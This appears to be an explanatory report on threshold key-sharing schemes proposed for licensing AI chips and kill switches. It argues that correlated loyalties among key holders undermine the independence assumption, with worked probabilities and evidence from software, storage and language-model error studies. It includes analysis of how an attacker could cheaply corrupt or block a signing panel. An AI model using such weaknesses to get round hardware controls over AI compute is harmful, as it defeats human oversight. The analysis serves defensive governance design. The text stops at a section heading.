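# Correlated loyalties among key holders and the independence assumption of threshold schemes

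## How threshold schemes work and where AI chips would use them

A threshold scheme divides control over a cryptographic key among several people or organisations, so that a set number of them must act together to use it. A bank might split the key for its largest transfers among five officers and require any three of them to use it. In a "k of n" scheme, each of n holders keeps one piece of the key, called a share. Any k holders can use the key together but no smaller group can, so the scheme tolerates t = k − 1 corrupted holders.

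Researchers in AI policy have proposed using these schemes to control AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run AI models. A chip would stop working unless it regularly received a signed permission. A panel of regulators, auditors or states would share the signing key, so that no thief or government could issue permissions alone.

That protection depends on the holders as well as the mathematics. A panel of nine holders, any five of whom can sign, is safe only if nobody is likely to bribe, coerce, hack or mislead five of them at the same time. If five of the nine take orders from one government, a single order is enough, and the nine holders protect the key about as well as one would. A common cause is an event, order, flaw or attacker that compromises several holders at once, and a bloc is the group of holders it compromises.

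### Splitting a key

A key is a very large number. Giving each holder a few of its digits is a bad way to share it, because a holder with half the digits has only the other half left to guess, and losing one piece loses the key. Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently published better methods in 1979, and *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), a survey for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains both. Shamir's method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through one point.

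Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A trusted person, the dealer, picks a random slope, say 4, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 4x. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. All the arithmetic is modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13, so every result lies between 0 and 12.

- Holder 1 receives f(1) = 11.
- Holder 2 receives f(2) = 15, which leaves 2.
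- Holder 3 receives f(3) = 19, which leaves 6.

When holders 1 and 2 pool their shares, they see the height go from 11 to 2 in one step, so the slope is −9, which is 4 modulo 13. One step back from 11 gives 11 − 4 = 7, the secret. Holders 2 and 3 find the same slope from 6 − 2 = 4, and two steps back from 2 gives 2 − 8 = −6, which is again 7 modulo 13.

Holder 1's share shows only that the secret and the slope add up to 11. A secret of 0 requires a slope of 11, a secret of 1 requires a slope of 10, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the thirteen possible secrets. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, all thirteen secrets remain equally likely. A faster computer would not help, because one share contains no information about the secret.

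Real schemes use a prime hundreds of bits long instead of 13, and a curve instead of a line when k is larger than 2. For the panel of nine, the dealer draws a random polynomial of degree four and hands out nine points on it. Any five points determine the curve, while four are consistent with every possible value of the secret.

Holders can also replace their shares without changing the secret. They draw a new random line through the same height at x = 0, take new points and erase the old ones. A thief who stole one share last year and another this year then has points on two different lines, which don't reveal the secret. Regular refreshing is a good defence against someone who compromises holders one at a time, but it does little when a common cause lets an attacker get k shares between refreshes.

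### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir's method protects a key only while it is stored. To use the key, someone has to collect k shares and rebuild it on one computer, which then holds the whole key. Threshold signatures let the shareholders sign together without rebuilding the key.

A digital signature is a number that only the owner of a private key can compute from a message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. In RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, the signer raises the message m to a secret power d and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number N. Brandão and colleagues show how three holders can do this jointly. For example, let N = 33 and d = 7, with 3 as the public checking exponent. For this N, adding 20 to the exponent doesn't change the remainder, so a dealer can split 7 into 9, 15 and 3, which add up to 27, or 7 plus 20.

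To sign the message 2, each holder raises 2 to the power of its own share. The results modulo 33 are 17, 32 and 8. Anyone can multiply these modulo 33 to get 29, the same signature a single signer would get by raising 2 to the power 7. None of the three holders learned or used the number 7 in the process. Cubing 29 modulo 33 gives the original message, 2, so the signature is valid.

In this toy version, all three holders must take part. Extending it to any k of n is harder because the holders must not learn the number 20 (anyone who knows it can derive the private key), but cryptographers solved that problem long ago. The finished signature looks the same as one from a single signer, so a chip needs only one public key and an ordinary checking circuit, but it cannot identify which holders signed. A related method, the multi-signature, gives each holder its own key pair, so the checker can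 identify who signed and apply rules more complex than a count of signers.

The dealer who splits the key sees all of it and could keep a copy, and nine honest holders would be no protection against that. For many signature methods, the holders can avoid this problem by generating the key jointly, so that it never exists in one place. This is possible for RSA but laborious.

### Two ways for a panel to fail

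A panel can fail in two ways. In a signing failure, k corrupted holders sign something the rules forbid. In a blocking failure, n − k + 1 or more holders, known as a blocking coalition, refuse to sign something they should, leaving too few to reach k.

| Threshold | Corrupted holders who can sign anything | Refusing holders who can stop all signing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
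| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to n + 1, here ten, so a designer who raises k to make misuse harder makes obstruction easier by the same amount. Avoiding this tradeoff requires adding holders, which helps only if the new ones do not belong to a bloc already on the panel.

A court order, a power cut or a broken hardware security module (HSM, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs with them) can stop a holder from taking part, just as a hostile refusal does. A corrupted holder can also take part but send a wrong partial result. In the three-way RSA example, a single wrong result ruins the signature. More robust schemes detect the wrong result and continue with the other holders, so that it counts as one more refusal.

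Splitting a key also gives attackers more targets. Brandão and colleagues warn that with a low threshold, breaking a shared key can be easier than breaking an ordinary one, even when each holder needs its own separate attack. An intruder facing a 2-of-9 panel can succeed by compromising any of 36 pairs of holders, and nine modest offices may be easier to break into than one good vault. If holders can become corrupted and nobody ever restores them, the number of corrupted holders can only rise over time, so it is important to refresh shares and replace compromised equipment. These weaknesses exist even without correlation among holders, so a higher threshold does not by itself mean higher security.

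### Where independence enters

A security proof for a threshold scheme shows that an attacker who controls any t holders at once cannot learn the key or forge a signature. The attacker can read everything those holders know and, in stronger versions of the proof, make them send any messages it chooses. The proof covers every possible set of t holders, which for the panel of nine means all 126 sets of four.

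Such a proof makes no assumption about how likely any of those sets is, so correlation cannot break the theorem. It holds whether the four are strangers on four continents or ministries of one government. If the largest bloc on a panel has no more than t members, the scheme survives the loss of the entire bloc, however closely its members are tied. But the guarantee covers at most t corrupted holders. If five of nine are corrupted, it no longer applies, and in Shamir's scheme those five can compute the key.

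The theorem doesn't show that five of the nine institutions are unlikely to go bad together, and the designer of a panel needs to know that too. The usual reasoning is that each institution is reliable, so the chance that any one goes bad is small and the chance that five do is tiny. Multiplying the small chances together in this way is valid only if the corruption of one holder makes the corruption of another no more likely. This condition, the independence assumption, is a claim about governments, suppliers and staff, so the designer has to find evidence for it outside cryptography.

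Brandão and colleagues at NIST write that a threshold value alone does not show how difficult it is to compromise that many components. For example, if every component runs an operating system with the same bug, an attacker who finds it may need almost no extra effort to break them all, in which case the shared key is as easy to steal as an unshared one with that bug. They note that components can also be too similar in other ways, such as their network protocols, hardware designs, physical locations and passwords. They recommend several levels of diversity, and they want anyone who presents a scheme to state whether compromises across components are common, independent or sequential. They also concede that, however diverse the components are, nobody knows how much effort an attacker will spend until the attack comes.

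*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, January 2026), the newest NIST document, invites cryptographers to submit threshold schemes for public analysis. Under its opening definition, the joint computation remains secure as long as the number of corrupted parties stays within a threshold. Submitters must prove security against holders who actively misbehave. They must also argue for security against an attacker who chooses its victims as the protocol runs, and discuss ways to recover from compromise. These demanding conditions all concern what an attacker can do with a limited number of holders. As before, whoever picks the holders has to judge whether a real attacker will stay within that limit.

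NIST wants to use its call for submissions to build a public body of reference material for later recommendations. It has not yet selected a scheme. The timetable set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for complete submissions, with a first NIST report planned for around 2027. By 2019, international standards bodies had standardised some elements of secret sharing, and FIPS 140-2, a US standard for cryptographic equipment, required that n − 1 components of a split key reveal nothing about it except its length. Neither fully covers joint signing without ever rebuilding the key.

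### The licence cycle in an AI chip

The most detailed account of what a panel's key might control comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. In this design the manufacturer scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Every block guards some simple function that the chip cannot do without, such as a piece of addition logic or a switch that routes data. The blocks are cheap. Each takes under 40,000 transistors, and ten thousand of them would fill less than one per cent of an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion. Each block goes through the same cycle:

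1. The block generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number that it will use only once. The chip passes the nonce out to the authoriser, probably by way of the chip's owner.
2. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence valid for that nonce alone.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the signature is good, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
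4. Each operation that the block permits takes one off the allowance.
5. At zero, the block halts the function it guards. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power.

The nonce stops an owner from using one licence twice. The shrinking allowance is needed because a regulator cannot send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. Petrie therefore makes "off" the default and has the chip request permission to stay on. An attacker could get round this only by disabling most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the logic beside them.

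Because of this default, holders who refuse to sign can shut down every chip that depends on the key once the current licences run out, whereas on an ordinary signing panel they would only delay some business. A blocking coalition needs five holders on a 5-of-9 panel and only one on a 9-of-9 panel. Petrie lists the blocking of legitimate use among the things the system must prevent, and suggests licences that last for days, so that there is time to repair a broken connection. A deadlocked panel would have the same time to resolve its dispute.

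A signing failure would be just as sweeping. Whoever controls the private key can issue unlimited licences, and nobody can revoke the key because its public half is built into the silicon. Petrie would limit the damage with HSMs, separate keys for separate batches of chips, and a quorum of key holders. If the key were lost, the chips would stop for good, so Petrie also recommends encrypted backups in several places, though each backup could itself be stolen.

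The panel's membership can change even though the public key is built into the chips. Brandão and colleagues note that holders can reshare a secret to a new group, even with a different threshold, while the public key stays the same. But the old shares still work, so if k former holders secretly keep theirs, they can go on signing licences for as long as the chips last.

The number of licences is also a problem. In one estimate, Petrie assumes a million chips, a thousand blocks per chip and two licences per block per day, which would require two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 every second. A committee could not deliberate on each one at that rate, so unless a revised design let one signature cover many nonces, each holder would have to set a policy and leave the signing to software. An attacker could then corrupt a holder by compromising its software, even if no official had changed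 sides.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie 2024) describes an earlier and simpler version, in which a firmware update adds licensing to existing chips. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and permits a certain number of clock cycles. The sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which at 1.5 billion cycles a second is a little under eight days. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the chip accepts the firmware because the chip's manufacturer signed it. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could therefore load altered firmware and bypass the regulator. Splitting the licence key among nine holders would not prevent this, because the signing key belongs to a tenth party outside the panel.

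### What the proposals say about the holders

The designs describe the hardware in detail but say little about who would hold the keys. The 2024 paper suggests that several different regulators sign each licence, or some fraction of them such as two thirds. With nine regulators, a two-thirds threshold would require six to sign a licence and four to block one. Petrie leaves open which organisations these would be, but advises against chipmakers, who might hesitate to refuse a customer for fear of bad publicity. To guard against key theft, the 2025 paper proposes a quorum of "multiple independent parties". Petrie does not define "independent" there and treats who authorises chips as outside the paper's scope, mentioning only domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement as possibilities. Regulators in one country share a government, while states under a treaty may or may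 not share an alliance.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) considers joint control over large training runs instead of continuous licensing. Chips would begin a job only once all the parties had signed it, which is an n-of-n threshold. The parties could be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. "Independent" seems to mean independent of the company under audit, and the proposal sets no test for whether the parties are independent of one another. An auditor could be independent of the company but rely for its income on contracts from a regulator that holds another share.

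The same paper also discusses the blocking problem. Joint control makes it harder for one actor to go ahead alone, but it also gives enormous power to everyone with a veto, and the paper cites cases where well-meant vetoes stopped desirable progress. Another practical difficulty it raises is that holders need to know enough about a training run to judge it, but the details may be commercially sensitive. A holder who sees too little has to rely on someone else's summary, and if all the holders rely on the same one, a misleading summary can get all of them to sign.

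They cite permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person to open, as a precedent. The comparison is useful but limited. These locks guard against a rogue or mistaken individual, and the people who operate them normally serve under one chain of command, so an order from the top is meant to move them all together. A panel that is supposed to restrain governments needs members who cannot all be moved by the same order.

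Secret sharing and threshold signatures are working cryptography, and nuclear weapons have multi-person locks. Some of the hardware for firmware licensing may also exist, since Petrie infers from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 has secure boot and protection against reinstalling old firmware. The security blocks, the licences and the panels that would sign them are still only proposals. Sastry and colleagues call technical enforcement of this kind "highly speculative" and describe their mechanisms as directions for investigation.

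### One office instead of a panel

American lawmakers took a different route on 23 July 2026, when Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, but would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the country's intelligence chief, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes the trigger as a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend.

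In threshold terms, this is a panel of one. The Secretary must consult two officials, but they hold no share and cannot veto the order. A single office could therefore order a harmful shutdown because it is mistaken or captured, or withhold a necessary one because it is reluctant. The arrangement has advantages in an emergency, since one office can act within hours and everyone knows whom to blame. It involves no key. The order goes to a company whose staff could defy it, and the bill relies on fines of up to $20 million a day to discourage them from doing so.

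The bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers such a system to others, the bill would apply only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the current Congress ends.

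H.R. 9917 is one of several proposals. Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point to a Senate bill, another House bill and an executive order from California's governor, and note that only some of the proposals would let government officials order a shutdown. They add that a kill switch can act at many levels, from blocking one internet address to disconnecting a single chip or a whole data centre, and that whoever has technical control at each level may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, think it is dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown.

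## How correlation changes the chance that a threshold is reached

Suppose that each holder on the 5-of-9 panel has a 5% chance of corruption during the life of the key. Nobody has measured this rate for real holders, so the 5% is only an illustration, but keeping it fixed makes it possible to compare different kinds of dependence. If the holders are independent, the number of corrupted ones follows the binomial distribution:

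P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

Here p is the chance that one holder is corrupted, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders from n. There are 126 ways to choose five holders from nine, and each has a probability of 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁴, so the chance of exactly five corrupted holders is 0.0032%. Adding the terms for six, seven, eight and nine brings the total to about 0.0033%, or one in 30,000.

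The models below all start from the same panel and change only how the corruption of one holder goes with the corruption of another.

### One cause that takes a whole bloc

Suppose five of the nine holders form a bloc, and a single event with probability c = 2% corrupts all five. To keep each member's total risk at 5%, its separate risk q has to satisfy (1 − 0.02) × (1 − q) = 0.95, which makes q about 3.1%. The chance of a breach is then

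P(breach) = c + (1 − c) × P(at least five fall separately)

The second term is about 0.001%, so the total is almost exactly 2%. That is about 600 times the figure for independent holders, although no holder is less reliable than before. Better vetting of individual holders would barely help, because the 2% would remain even if q fell to zero.

A bloc smaller than the threshold still raises the chance that the threshold is reached, because once the bloc is corrupted, fewer other holders need to be. If a bloc of four is corrupted, one more holder out of the other five is enough, and the chance that at least one of them is corrupted is 23%. The table keeps the probability of the common cause at 2% and each holder's total risk at 5%.

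| Size of the bloc | Chance of five or more corrupted | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| No bloc | 0.0033% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0095% | 3 times |
| 3 | 0.067% | 20 times |
| 4 | 0.45% | 140 times |
| 5 | 2.0% | 600 times |

Suppose the panel grows to 21 holders with a threshold of 11. If all twelve newcomers are independent of the bloc and of each other, the original five need six more corrupted holders to reach the threshold, and the chance of a breach drops to about 0.0002%. If six of the twelve newcomers belong to the bloc, it again has enough members to sign alone, and the chance is still 2%. This could happen if an alliance kept its majority as the panel expanded.

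### Shared conditions that raise everyone's risk

Often, conditions such as a war scare or a wave of bribery make corruption more likely for every holder, rather than a single event corrupting a fixed list of them. Suppose a coin flip decides between a calm period, in which no holder is ever corrupted, and a tense one, in which each has a 10% chance of being corrupted. Holders are independent within either period, and each one's average risk is still 5%. But the chance of a breach in the tense period is 0.089%, so the overall chance is 0.045%, about 13 times what it would be if the holders were fully independent with a constant 5% risk.

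Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general form of this calculation at NASA. They were studying sets of programs that vote on an answer, but the mathematics is the same for holders. Let θ be each holder's chance of corruption under some set of conditions, and let h(θ) be the binomial chance that at least k of n fall at that θ. If G describes how often each value of θ occurs, then

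P(breach) = ∫ h(θ) dG(θ)

which is an average of h over all the conditions the panel might meet. The beta-binomial model is the special case in which θ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. It gives

P(exactly j corrupted) = C(n, j) × B(j + a, n − j + b) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. The average risk is a / (a + b), and the correlation between any two holders is ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1). An average of 5% with ρ = 0.2 therefore requires a = 0.2 and b = 3.8. The chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine corrupted holders are then 0.806%, 0.411%, 0.188%, 0.071% and 0.017%. They add up to 1.49%, some 450 times the independent figure.

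| Correlation ρ | Chance of five or more corrupted | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0033% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.14% | 40 times |
| 0.1 | 0.49% | 150 times |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 450 times |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 1,200 times |
| 1 | 5% | 1,500 times |

Most of the increase in the chance of a breach comes at low correlations. A correlation of 0.05 makes a breach 40 times as likely as it would be if the holders acted independently, yet it would be hard to detect in any realistic record of their behaviour.

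Correlation leaves the average number of corrupted holders at 0.45 but concentrates the corruption in fewer, worse episodes. At ρ = 0.2, the panel has no corrupted holders 77% of the time, compared with 63% under independence. Someone who watched both panels for a while would probably mistake the correlated one for the safer one because its record was cleaner.

The next table shows what happens as the panel grows, with a simple majority as the threshold throughout.

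| Panel | Breach chance if independent | Breach chance at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 holder | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.7% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.0033% | 1.5% |
| 11 of 21 | 0.0000001% | 1.1% |
| Unlimited holders | 0 | 0.80% |

Nine correlated holders give less protection than three independent ones, and no number of further holders gets the risk below 0.80%. In 0.80% of cases, conditions are bad enough to push θ above one half, and a larger panel then only makes a corrupted majority more certain. (A common shortcut, the effective number n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), converts these nine holders into about 3.5.)

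A single value of ρ can understate the chance of a breach when correlation is concentrated in one group. In the previous model, any two members of the bloc of five have a correlation of 0.39 with each other and almost none with outsiders, so the average over all 36 pairs of holders is about 0.11. A beta-binomial panel with that average correlation has a breach chance of roughly 0.5%, compared with 2% for the panel with the bloc. The correlations that matter are those among holders who together can reach the threshold. Eckhardt and Lee similarly questioned whether one coefficient in an earlier software model could capture so much variation.

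### The beta factor in safety engineering

Engineers who run nuclear plants and chemical works have dealt with this problem for decades, because they install spare pumps, valves and generators and then have to estimate how often all the spares fail together. The beta-factor method is their simplest tool. It splits each component's failure rate λ in two:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures that affect only one component. The second covers failures from shared causes, and the method assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group.

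For the nine holders, β = 10% divides the 5% risk into a separate risk of 4.5% and a shared risk of 0.5%. The chance of a breach is then 0.5% from the shared cause plus about 0.002% from separate causes. Even β = 1% gives 0.053%, which is 16 times the independent figure. Because the shared cause compromises every holder, the chance of a breach is at least β × p whatever n and k are, so this minimum is the same for a 9-of-9 panel as for a 5-of-9 panel.

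This is pessimistic for large groups, since many real causes disable only some of the components. American nuclear analysts therefore mostly use more detailed versions. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the alpha-factor model, in which αₖ is the share of failure events that disabled exactly k components of a group. For one class of motor-driven pump failures, α₂ is 1.07%, but it depends a great deal on the cause and was 3.47% for environmental causes such as debris or extreme temperature.

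These numbers come from a national database of failures. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events at US plants in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020, two of which disabled a whole group. The decline is good for safety, but they warn that it makes the factors harder to estimate. Published beta factors can also be too low. Engineers who reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas facilities arrived at higher values than many data sources give. No such records exist for key holders for AI chips, so any β for them is a judgement.

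### When correlation does harm

Positive correlation doesn't always harm a panel, because the curve h(θ) for a 5-of-9 panel is S-shaped. It is convex below θ = ½ and concave above it, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for majority voting. If θ varies only below ½, the bad periods add more risk than the good periods remove. When holders are nearly always honest, the panel is already almost perfectly safe, so a calm year can reduce its risk only slightly, while a tense year can increase it much more.

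For other thresholds the bend comes at θ = (k − 1) / (n − 1), which is 0.75 for a 7-of-9 panel. A simple test covers cases where θ can fall on either side of the bend. If the tangent to h at the average risk p is no higher than 1 at θ = 1, the curve never dips below the tangent, and any variation in θ around p raises the chance of a breach or leaves it unchanged. For five of nine, this holds whenever the average risk is below about 30%.

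At the other extreme, suppose each holder has an 80% chance of being corrupted. At least five of nine holders will be corrupted 98% of the time if they are independent, but only 80% of the time if they are always corrupted together. Correlation helps here because the holders are all honest at the same times, even though those times are rare.

Political theorists reached the same result by studying majority votes. Condorcet's jury theorem, from eighteenth-century France, concerns a group voting independently on a yes-or-no question. If each member is right more often than not, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. The majority of a large group is almost certainly wrong if each member is wrong more often than not. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha 1991, final version 1992) relaxes the independence condition and finds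 that the majority's probability of being right still approaches 1 if the average covariance between votes is small enough.

With more correlation than that, larger groups still do better than small ones, but their accuracy no longer approaches certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) prove a version of the theorem in which "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups", and the table of panel sizes above shows the same pattern. Votes can be correlated even if the voters never talk to each other. *Jury Theorems* gives the example of a trial in which guilt is easier to detect than innocence, so the jurors tend to be right together when the defendant is guilty and wrong together when the defendant is innocent. Similarly, nine regulators who each examine a licence request alone could all miss the same well-made forgery.

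Correlation has different effects on the risk of corruption and the risk that refusals block a panel. Suppose now that the 5% is each holder's chance of refusing to sign. On a 9-of-9 panel, a single refusal blocks everything. With independent holders that happens 37% of the time, but at ρ = 0.2 it happens only 23% of the time, because refusals cluster and nine do no more damage than one. On a 7-of-9 panel, where it takes three refusals, the same correlation raises the chance of a block from 0.8% to 5.7%. Raising k towards seven to protect against correlated corruption therefore makes the panel more vulnerable to correlated refusals.

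### Programs written separately

This arithmetic would matter little if separate actors failed independently. The best-known test of whether they do comes from N-version programming, a software method that dates from the 1970s. Several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method's promised reliability depends on the teams making unrelated mistakes.

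*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment with 27 versions of a small anti-missile program. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a version without discussing the work with each other. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested reference program.

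Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times the 127 or so that their individual failure rates imply under independence. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. The test statistic for independence was about 100, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases at limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them can be zero as well as 180 degrees. The common faults in the first analysis all involved programs from both universities, so these mistakes didn't spread through a shared classroom.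 The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

Eckhardt and Lee had already explained how this could happen. In their model, an input's difficulty is the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If difficulty varies, programs written in complete isolation still fail together on the hard inputs. Failures are independent only if every input is equally hard, which they thought unlikely in most applications. In one of their examples, programs fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate of the vote below one in a billion, but with moderately varied difficulty it takes seventeen. They also constructed a case in which seven versions do better than any larger number, because most programmers get a few of the inputs wrong and adding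 versions makes a wrong majority on those inputs more likely.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse these critics of misstating what the experiment had done. They had acknowledged from the start that the programmers were students, that the programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and that the result holds for one application. They concluded only that reliability may be lower than a calculation assuming independence predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. A later extension of the theory, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, found that programs are less likely to fail at the same time when the teams writing them deliberately use different methods. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026),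 language models have made extra versions so cheap to produce that people are again experimenting with many versions of one specification.

Knight and Leveson could reject independence because their programs failed often enough for them to count the failures. Confirming independence is much harder. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption when failures have to be extremely rare, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. The designer of a key panel is in a harder position still, because there is only one panel and it can't be run a million times.

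### Copies of data at Google

A large study at Google found strong correlation in hardware failures too, although hardware has a better reputation for independence than software. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (Ford, Labelle and colleagues, 2010) covers a year of failures in tens of storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 servers. It counts failures as a burst when each began within two minutes of the one before. Bursts of at least two servers accounted for 37% of all failures, compared with about 8% expected by chance if failures were unrelated. Power cuts took down many servers within seconds, and software upgrades took them down at regular intervals. The servers in a burst of ten or more were rarely all on different racks.

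Ford and colleagues used a mathematical model of these failure patterns to calculate how long data would last, on average, before becoming unavailable. They then repeated the calculation with the same total number of failures but no correlation. The schemes they compared included keeping whole copies and using Reed–Solomon codes, which divide the data into coded pieces so that, for example, any six of nine can rebuild it. A 6-of-9 key panel has the same structure.

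| Scheme | Days to unavailability, with correlation | Days if failures were independent | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 copies | 147,000 | 499,000 | 3 times |
| 3 copies | 6.8 million | 1.35 billion | 200 times |
| 4 copies | 140 million | 2.75 trillion | 20,000 times |
| 5 copies | 2.4 billion | 9 quadrillion | 3.7 million times |
| Any 6 of 9 pieces | 10.3 million | 4.95 trillion | 480,000 times |

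The more redundancy a scheme has, the more a calculation that assumes independence overstates its expected lifetime. Under that assumption, going from four copies to five should have multiplied the lifetime by about 3,300, but the increase was only 17-fold. The absolute figures are rough. The model's predictions were off by factors of about three and five in two clusters where the team could compare them with reality, but those errors are far smaller than the 480,000-fold overestimate from assuming independence.

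Faster repair did little to offset the effect of correlation. With independent failures, cutting repair time by 10% would reduce the 6-of-9 scheme's unavailability by 19%. With correlated failures, even a 90% cut in repair time reduces unavailability by only 6%, because the failures in a burst happen before any repair can begin.

Spreading the copies across clusters helped much more. Four copies in one cluster last 140 million days on average, while two copies in each of two clusters last about 10.8 billion days, or 77 times as long. This calculation still assumes independence, but between data centres rather than servers. That is more plausible, but it needs checking because data centres can share a power plant or network link. Someone who spreads key holders over several countries is likewise assuming independence between countries rather than between individual holders.

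### Errors shared by language models

The newest evidence concerns AI systems, and it may bear directly on chip licensing because key holders who leave signing to software could use language models to screen requests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, answered by 349 models, pairs of models agreed in 42% of these cases. Random guessing among the wrong options would have produced 13%. On a second set, with 71 models, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

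Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more than others. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Picking the best available model for each holder would therefore tend to produce a panel of models that make the same mistakes.

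In another simulation, up to twenty employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If twenty employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

Every model can get the same question wrong, much as many programmers can mishandle the same input. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions. The vote scored low partly because of correlation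 and partly because it gave weaker models the same weight as the best one.

### Accidents and attackers

The programs, disks and language models in these studies failed by accident, whereas a panel that guards a valuable key has to expect deliberate attempts to corrupt its holders. The formulas still apply. If one cause can corrupt k holders, the risk is at least the probability of that cause, and adding holders whom it also reaches won't reduce that minimum. The studies also give good reason to distrust separation as evidence of independence, since different universities, racks and companies shared more failures than people had assumed.

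Failure rates measured with random inputs don't apply to deliberate attacks. The probability of an accidental joint failure depends on how often its common cause comes up. Knight and Leveson's random tests produced a joint failure in about one of every 800 cases, but an attacker who knew one of the inputs responsible could submit it every time and raise the rate to 100%. Eckhardt and Lee's formula weights inputs by how often users supply them, so the average it gives has no meaning when an attacker chooses the input.

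It makes more sense to think about an attacker in terms of cost. Suppose corrupting a holder separately costs one unit, and corrupting a supplier that serves five of the nine holders costs three. Reaching those five through the supplier then costs three units instead of five. If the panel grows to 21 holders with a threshold of 11, and the same supplier serves 11 of them, the separate route costs eleven units but the supplier route still costs three. The cheapest route determines the attacker's cost, however expensive the others are. Compromising the supplier is also likely to be harder to detect, since it creates one chance of exposure, while bribing eleven officials creates eleven. A known common cause does help the defender, though, by providing a single place to guard.

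An attacker also changes the 5%. Corrupting one holder of a 5-of-9 key is useless on its own, so an attacker who can't reach five may never start, while one who already has four has a strong reason to pursue a fifth. The attacker's plan therefore correlates corruption even among holders who share no supplier, staff or government. The 2% in the nine-holder example would have to come from a judgement about who wants the key and which holders they can reach, because the failure records of pumps, disks and programs contain no information about either.

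## Holders that share a government or an alliance

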